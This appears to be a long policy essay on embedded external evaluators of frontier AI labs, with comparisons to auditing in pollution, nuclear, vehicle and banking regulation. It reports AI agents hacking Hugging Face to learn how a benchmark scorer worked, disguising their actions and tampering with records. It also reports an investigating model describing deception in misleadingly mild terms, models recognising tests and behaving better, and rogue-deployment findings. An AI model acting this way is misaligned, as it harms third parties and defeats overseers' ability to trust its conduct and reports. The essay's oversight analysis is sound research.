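A test of a finished model could hardly have caught this. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI never meant to release it, so it would not have had a pre-release test. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure its full abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. An outsider who tested the public version could therefore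 have been right to pass it, yet learned nothing about what the same model might do inside the company.

OpenAI's own staff missed the attack too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

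Agents had already used the software store to communicate in May and caused an outage there in early July. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An embedded evaluator might have asked what caused the outage, but OpenAI's engineers had access to the same records and didn't foresee what the activity would lead to. Outsiders would have needed a reason to read those records differently, such as an assignment to look for agents escaping their limits.

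According to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed this summer that their systems had hacked third parties during tests.

### What investigators could establish afterwards

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They planned a two-day visit but returned twice and spent six days there in total. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received the agents' messages, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

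The investigators got more complete evidence by going back to OpenAI. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

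METR used this material to find that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Many people had thought the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers, but within hours of finding each other, the agents had already worked out how to generate them.

The investigators were less able to establish whether the records were reliable. More than 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised. The models under investigation had tried to tamper with the records, a risk auditors usually associate with the company. The attempts the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out that an agent had deleted or altered logs elsewhere.

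There was also far too much to read, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. But METR thinks a similar investigation would have been impossible in the same time without AI help, which used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

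The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's response. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI failed to notice, although the reason it failed matters more for judging whether it had been careful. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper investigations of the most serious ones. A log would also help embedded evaluators decide what to examine first.

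### Four claims to check

An evaluator with access to a whole company still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about *subversion* that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Apollo defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI covers the same four areas. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and each kind can fail for different reasons.

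| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Tests of versions saved during training; training data and scoring programs; a record of what staff changed and why | The part of the data that taught the behaviour is missing from the sample |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Realistic tests with many variations, and skilled people trying to provoke it | The model recognises the tests |
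| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs from everywhere the company runs the model, and a check for missing ones | Some uses go unrecorded, or an agent alters the record |
| The developer would detect subversive reasoning | The model's raw reasoning, and trials with planted examples to see whether the monitors catch them | The model's reasoning becomes unreadable, or leaves out what matters |

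Apollo has described the evidence for the first claim in most detail. The easiest step is to test *checkpoints*, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the evaluator, or it can let the evaluator question the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers. Direct questioning is more useful, but it exposes more of the model's reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models.

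If a checkpoint pretends to share its developers' aims in an evaluator's test, the test can't show whether it also did so in training and received high scores for it. That history matters a great deal, and only the training records can reveal it. The records may also show how hard the problem is to fix, since one faulty dataset is fairly easy to replace but a slight pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks is not.

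Outside researchers at Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, showed that models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. A test of one finished model could reveal this preference, but not that it had grown during training.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that something never happened. For about a week in July, OpenAI could sincerely have said that its agents had attacked nobody. An absence of reports is good evidence only if the monitoring works, so the third claim depends on the fourth. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it chose its moments well and its developers couldn't follow its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning readable would therefore give evaluators a chance of catching even a very careful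 schemer.

Evaluators can't develop these methods without access to real training runs, and companies hesitate to give access to people whose methods are unproven. Apollo therefore suggests that evaluators start with old training runs, whose secrets are less valuable, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo, reports evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the models'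 awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it, so some of the good behaviour in tests was a response to being tested.

A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency, a test would reveal that tendency nine times in ten, and a harmless model always passes. A pass then reduces the 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognises 20.6% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, a pass reduces the risk only to about 3%. If it recognises 90% of them, the risk is still about 9% after a pass.

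On these figures, a recognition rate of one in five isn't disastrous, because evaluators can run many tests and the model will fail to recognise most of them. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A scenario that offers a model an unguarded chance to escape may look more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so the model may be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically, and should use game theory to check what a pass would prove about such models.

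Researchers may also be undercounting how often models recognise tests, because much of the evidence comes from models' written-out reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Transluce found a similar effect when it changed who a model thought it was talking to while keeping the task the same. The average effects were small, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when they thought they were talking to employees of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but in newer models this is "no longer visible". An embedded evaluator who identifies herself to a model may therefore see slightly different behaviour than an ordinary user would.

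Results from Google are somewhat more encouraging. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) used coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code to build *honeypots*, tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The Gemini models rarely showed signs of recognising these tests, and when they did, the cause was usually a prompt urging them to act more independently rather than the setting. They didn't scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to pursue goals.

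Krakovna and colleagues work at Google, so they could use its real code to make the tests realistic. This is a good argument for embedding, since an outsider working through a public interface has to invent a company, and a capable model may notice that the company isn't real.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after Amodei's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, and discusses how to make the results of such access useful. Access lets evaluators collect observations, but these become evidence only if the evaluators say what they expected to see if the company's claim were false, and how likely they were to notice it.

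*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what someone measured and which claims the measurement supports. OpenAI's guide to outside evaluations similarly recommends that reports state which claim a test was meant to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. It adds that the software around a model can change how well the model uses tools or recovers from mistakes. Two teams could therefore test the same model and reach different results because one gave it better tools.

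Many tests fall short of this standard. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that many scheming tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Without controls, researchers can't tell whether a model misbehaved because of the temptation in the scenario or would have done so anyway. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

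Repeatable methods would help with part of this. If two teams can run the same procedure on the same logs and get similar results, readers don't have to rely as much on either team's judgement. The company could also repeat the procedure next quarter to see whether it had improved, and another company could use it to compare results. Taylor, who set up the American government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised tools for this reason.

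Repeating a search can give an estimate of $p$. Suppose two teams search a company's logs independently. The first finds 12 serious faults, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are found by both. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's faults, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the teams have found 14 of them. If only 3 faults overlapped, the estimated total would be about 40, and the two teams would have missed more than half. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method underestimates the total if some faults are harder for everyone to find, which is likely with AI, but it would still be more informative than a statement that the evaluators had full access.

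Evaluators could publish the test procedure but keep the scenarios secret, or write new ones each time, to keep developers from training models to pass a standard test. They would also need time for open-ended searching to find faults that nobody has a test for.

Few people can do this work. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because auditors can't check a role that none of them understands. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI falls far short of that. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* judged that Apollo, METR and the American government's testing centre lacked the time and model access for rigorous tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls outside assessment of frontier models "relatively nascent", and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports for NPR that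 many questions remain about the science and the field's independence.

### A reactor lid and a road test

Nuclear power has long had something like embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating power plant, where they have offices and access to nearly everything. They were at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in March 2002 when workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through some 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the high-pressure cooling water.

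The corrosion had taken years and produced plenty of signs. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors that kept clogging. They didn't realise how serious these signs could be, so they didn't fully report them to NRC colleagues who might have recognised the danger. The NRC was also less suspicious because it regarded Davis-Besse as a well-run plant. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid.

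The inspectors were on site and saw the clues, but they lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret them. A targeted inspection finally exposed the hole, and the NRC had demanded it only after cracks turned up in similar nozzles at another plant. AI evaluators could easily see clues they can't interpret too, particularly if a small team has to cover training, security and internal use. They would do better if they could consult specialists outside the company, which would be harder under a contract that stopped them from describing what they had seen.

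The engineers who exposed Volkswagen, by contrast, had no access to the company, but they knew how to measure exhaust and did it where the company wasn't expecting them. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run the full pollution controls only during the test. In 2013, a team at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the work, expecting to show that American diesels were clean.

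The BMW mostly met the limit for nitrogen oxides. One Volkswagen exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a California laboratory. The researchers could see that something was wrong but couldn't tell why. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models.

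Volkswagen had programmed its cars to pass the laboratory test, so official inspectors could have repeated it for years without finding the problem. Comparing the cars' performance in the laboratory and on the road exposed it. Evaluators could make a similar comparison for AI by taking ordinary tasks from a company's internal logs and checking whether a model behaves as well in them as it does in safety tests. This would work whether the company had trained the model to pass the tests or the model had come to recognise them by itself.

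Chiodo wants evaluators to do something like this by sampling models when the models don't seem to expect it. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. A model that misbehaves only when given a rare opportunity might look fine in a thousand routine tasks, so evaluators would still need honeypots like Google's.

The West Virginia team also had the advantage of testing Volkswagens, which anyone can get. Outsiders can test a public AI model just as freely, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Outsiders would have to test such a model inside the company, either with its permission or under a law that requires the test.

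## Will outside experts report what they see?

An evaluator who finds a fault still has to report it, and the company may have the right to delete the finding before publication. In the incentive condition, $h$ is the chance of honest reporting. It can fall even without bribery, because evaluators may want the company to invite them back or may have come to like the people whose work they are criticising.

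The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there on the private auditors who were supposed to check factories, before they studied extra inspections of the same kind of factory.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since the 1990s, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits several times, measures what comes out of the chimneys and pipes, and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the old system, the factory chose its auditor and paid a fee that was often too small to cover proper measurements. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the factory to hire someone else next time.

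*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years. They assigned auditors to these factories by lottery and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, in what the researchers call *back-checks*. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

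Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

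If every violation the old auditors reported was real, they reported about 12% of all violations. In the earlier example, exposure costs a company 30 units and the safety measure costs 10. A 12% chance of exposure gives an expected loss of 3.6, so the company skips the measure despite regular audits. If the new system cut false passes for smoke by the same 80%, auditors would report about 82% of violations, and the expected loss would rise to about 25.

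The researchers made their changes together, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. The lottery and the central pool removed the auditor's reason to please the factory. But an auditor on a fixed fee can still save a day's work by inventing the numbers, and the back-checks made that risky. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment more widely in 2015.

AI evaluators differ from these auditors, so the 12% may not apply to them. Gujarat's auditors were small businesses in a crowded market and sent their reports to an official, while most of the evaluators inside AI companies work for non-profits that publish under their own names and care what other researchers think of them. But a second engineer can check an auditor's report by measuring the chimney's emissions again, whereas the quality of a company's monitoring is a matter of judgement, which an evaluator can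 soften without writing anything false.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

AI companies pick their own evaluators, which is the one feature AI oversight shares with the old Gujarat system. Anthropic invited METR, and OpenAI invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Companies' terms for outside assessors differ a good deal. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up any right to block METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. OpenAI has a separate arrangement with each of its four assessors, and most of these arrangements are narrower in scope.

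| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff Transluce sends |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; Apollo's general policy is to charge a market rate |
| Duration | In place by 15 October 2026 | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks; METR's first assessment covers one large training run |
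| Access to systems | Internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk team uses | Selected models, saved versions, training records and tests, depending on the assessor |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories defined in advance, though Anthropic had a broader right in METR's November assessment | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information, plus a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |
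| Right to disclose redactions | METR may describe them and say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

METR has gone furthest in refusing money from AI companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to and free use of their models. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and lists its funders as individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. This doesn't seem to have left METR short of money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

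Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as their counterparts do in older industries. It won't accept a fee that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off any evaluation of that company. These rules are sensible, but the one on fees wouldn't have helped much in Gujarat. An auditor there could be promised the same fee for any result and still know that he would lose the next contract if he reported honestly.

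Goodfire is in an odder position because, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Having rejected such an offer, Goodfire is plainly not desperate for OpenAI's approval, but its position still differs from that of an auditor whose client has never considered buying it.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, is a harder case because it sells businesses help adopting Anthropic's models.

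The operational half is difficult for anyone who works inside an AI company. METR needs access to do the research its donors are paying for, and Anthropic can end that access, so access works rather like a fee. Transluce is in a similar position. It and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating for the second, much as an auditor in Gujarat did.

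Two studies of other industries suggest that evaluators respond to this kind of pressure. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit instead of the brand, and when the same person had audited the factory before. The auditors were not randomly assigned, so differences between the factories may explain some of the results, but both patterns fit the idea that auditors go easier on people they depend on or know.

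*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A larger supply of AI evaluators may therefore not make oversight more reliable. Leicht is right that a government shouldn't depend on METR alone, but if AI companies keep choosing their own evaluators, having more evaluators also gives the companies more chances to find a lenient one.

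### METR's ties and its record

Gyges objected to METR partly because of its social ties to AI developers, which refusing their money doesn't remove. The people who evaluate frontier AI and the people who build it often know each other, and went to the same conferences and worried about the same risks years before either group was famous. An evaluator may be more reluctant to embarrass a friend than a client. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

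Rules can deal with some of this. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules work better on things people can list, such as shares, job offers and family members, than on friendship or a shared outlook.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's survey of how people used the model was poor evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could automate all of it.

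METR relied on Anthropic's cooperation for its original review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it had seen for that review, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see.

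Five months after that criticism, Anthropic gave METR desks in its office. A Gujarat factory would have done the opposite. Perhaps Anthropic wanted criticism, or thought an evaluator with a reputation for independence would be more valuable to it. Either way, METR did not lose access for being honest, and other evaluators will have noticed.

METR's larger study from May, the *Frontier Risk Report*, depended on four companies, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes it as a close collaboration with them. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. So the collaboration didn't prevent a bad result. It may still have made some bad results easier to publish than others, since a finding about all four companies doesn't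 single any of them out. An evaluator that needs each company to take part next time has a reason to avoid ranking them.

Outside evaluators have not yet faced the hardest test of whether they will report what they see. METR has told Anthropic that its arguments were weak, but a company can accept that criticism and even advertise it. Both the evaluator and the company would have much more to lose if the evaluator concluded that the company should hold back a finished model worth billions of dollars.

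### What happens to examiners who stay

Banking has a longer record of examiners working inside the firms they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had failed to act before the financial crisis. Staff told him that people there deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

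Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She sued, alleging that her managers had fired her for refusing to change her finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the suit on legal grounds. The case is relevant because the alleged pressure came from her own managers. An evaluator's employer has to preserve its relationship with the company and can soften an honest report from the person on site.

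Those stories concern one institution, but *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to measuring the problem. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, which let the researchers compare how each group rated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Banks with relatively lenient state supervisors were also more likely to fail later, which suggests that the tougher ratings were more accurate.

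Agarwal and colleagues point to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, differences in resources as reasons for the state officials' leniency. They found no support for the more obvious explanation, that the officials hoped for jobs at the banks. Banning money and job offers to those who oversee AI companies may therefore leave a good deal of leniency in place. The state officials' leniency also counts against the view that legal power makes overseers honest, since both sets of examiners had that power.

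An evaluator who cares about AI safety may face a version of the state officials' problem. If she thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, she may worry that a harsh report would help them. She might then soften her findings for what she sees as the public good, and she would not have to disclose that motive on a conflict-of-interest form.

### What evaluators are free to publish

Even if the evaluator writes an honest report, the company's *redaction right*, its contractual right to remove material, determines how much of the report anyone reads.

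The first real test of this was an assessment METR published on 5 November of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. It had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on that material. It used that right fully, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

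That is a fairly good outcome for deterrence, because a company has reason to fear an unflattering conclusion even if the evidence stays secret. This conclusion spread, and NPR reports that it prompted calls for new regulation and concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

This outcome is worse for anyone who wants to know whether METR was right. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. Other scientists could help interpret the evidence, but they can't see it.

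Anthropic also had more room to redact the November assessment than its October announcement suggested. The announcement described narrow, predefined categories for redaction, but METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. At an AI company, that covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator would learn. The assessment may have had a separate agreement, but a reader who remembers only the announcement will overestimate how freely METR could write.

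Companies do have good reasons for some redactions. A safety report shouldn't help competitors train models faster. Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The right to disclose a redaction is valuable because a redaction can itself suggest bad news. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who can prove what a product is like but may choose to stay silent. Buyers assume the worst about silent sellers, so sellers with good products speak up, and then those with fairly good products have to speak up as well. If readers could see every redaction and companies had no innocent reason to redact, a company could hide the details of bad news but not the fact that it had some.

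Readers can infer less from a redaction when companies also redact for innocent reasons. Suppose half of all companies have damaging evidence and always redact it. If the others never redacted anything, a reader could be certain that any redaction hid damaging evidence. But if the others redact harmless evidence 60% of the time to protect trade secrets, a reader who sees a redaction should be only about 63% confident that it hides something damaging. Anthropic has agreed to let METR say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. This could help because METR has seen the evidence and can distinguish the two cases without revealing it.

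OpenAI's terms leave two larger gaps. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so under these terms Transluce could have discovered the model's behaviour in advance and been unable to tell the public. Transluce would still have given its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That might have prevented the attack, but only if the committee had acted on the findings.

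The second gap concerns what employees say. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo over lunch that her team switched off a monitor in August, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If it found nothing conclusive, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits the conclusions. There is a case for the rule, since employees can get things wrong in casual conversation, but few readers will be alarmed to learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

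### Whether employees will talk

An engineer's remark over lunch may be the evaluator's best lead, so it matters whether the engineer feels safe making it.

On 1 October 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that three researchers had left the company. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed they handled sensitive information outside company procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". The researchers denied the accusation that they had shared information with METR.

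Outsiders can't judge who is right, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. The effect on everyone else may be the same either way. An OpenAI employee with something awkward to tell an evaluator now has to be sure she is following the procedure, and the easiest way to be sure is to keep quiet. OpenAI could remove much of that doubt, with little downside, by giving employees clear written permission to talk.

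The pilots offer only some of it. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The employees most likely to contact Apollo unprompted are those who think a manager has ignored a problem, and under this rule OpenAI learns their names before they can describe the problem to Apollo.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She contrasts this with Altman's September promise of employee-like access, saying that an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would be unusual. Transluce also states in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

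OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All of this can be true and still fall short of what Altman promised. The most charitable reading is that he announced a long-term goal and his staff then had to work out the first step.

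EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by December Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps so far that Apollo won't be able to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

This is a bad sign for access but a fairly good one for honest reporting. Apollo publicly criticised a company in the middle of a pilot there, even though it needs that company's cooperation. It could do so because it had insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator without that right might have published a thin report and let readers assume that it had examined everything.

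However, complaints about access are easier to make than complaints about a model. They need no secret evidence, so a company has little to redact, and they protect the evaluator's reputation if the final report is weak. Apollo's willingness to complain about access is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Apollo would publish a damaging finding about OpenAI's models.

### Changing the terms

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter tried to set the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. OpenAI's pilots come closer to meeting the letter's condition on reaching the board than its condition on candid talks with staff. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Apollo's approved list falls well short of candid access to staff.

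The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators operate. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the terms it worked under, what it asked to see, and what OpenAI refused. If every evaluator did this in the same format, readers could compare how much each company lets outsiders see, even when the findings were secret.

Minimum conditions only work if evaluators turn down offers that don't meet them. An evaluator that does this alone may lose the work to another that accepts, as the New York garages lost drivers. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused, OpenAI would have trouble finding another evaluator the public would believe. They have this bargaining power because there are so few of them, and it will weaken as the field grows.

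None of these conditions changes who picks the evaluator. AI companies could change that by copying Gujarat's central pool. They would pay into a common fund, and a body they didn't control would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. Each developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a levy of only 0.1% would raise at least $3.3 million a year from each. That is in the range of what Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to cost.

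A pooled fund would suit Apollo better than METR, which has donors and doesn't want the companies' money, even indirectly. But METR would benefit too if the body running the fund also decided who got access, because it could then criticise Anthropic without wondering whether Anthropic would withdraw its access.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but perhaps three or four organisations can assess a frontier AI company, and each needs months to learn how that company works. Assigning evaluators at random every year would waste that knowledge. Keeping an evaluator at one company for two or three years before moving it to another would preserve more of what it learned, and would limit the familiarity that Short and colleagues found among returning auditors.

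Back-checks look more practical. A second team could take a random sample of the first team's conclusions, see the same evidence and report whether it agreed. It wouldn't need to repeat the whole assessment, because the possibility of a check discourages the first team from softening a finding. At present OpenAI's four assessors mostly answer different questions, so one could be lenient without another finding out. A drawback of back-checks is that the company would have to let more people see its secrets, though it already lets in six people from Apollo.

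Companies would also have to be prevented from leaving the pool. American banks have long had some choice of supervisor because they can change their type of charter, and the supervisors are funded partly by fees from the banks they oversee. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, changed its charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency.

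## Do companies fix what is reported?

Countrywide avoided a strict supervisor by changing its charter. A company that can't avoid its supervisor may still ignore an honest report. Whether it acts depends on how much the repair would cost and on the loss it suffers when someone reports a fault, which is $L$ in the incentive condition.

The longest record of how an AI company responds to outside criticism comes from Anthropic, which has let METR review its reports on the dangers of its models since 2025. METR has raised some objections more than once, so readers can compare its advice with what Anthropic did next.

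### A year of METR's reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but thought Anthropic was too sure that the model couldn't hide bad intentions. Opus 4 might have learned in training to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and it might also recognise a test without saying so there.

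METR saw drafts from August 2025 onwards, and Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, including some new ones.

Anthropic corrected one factual claim after METR asked about it. The company had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It changed the report and later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in several models. Anthropic may simply have been mistaken the first time, in which case METR helped it find an error without changing its incentives.

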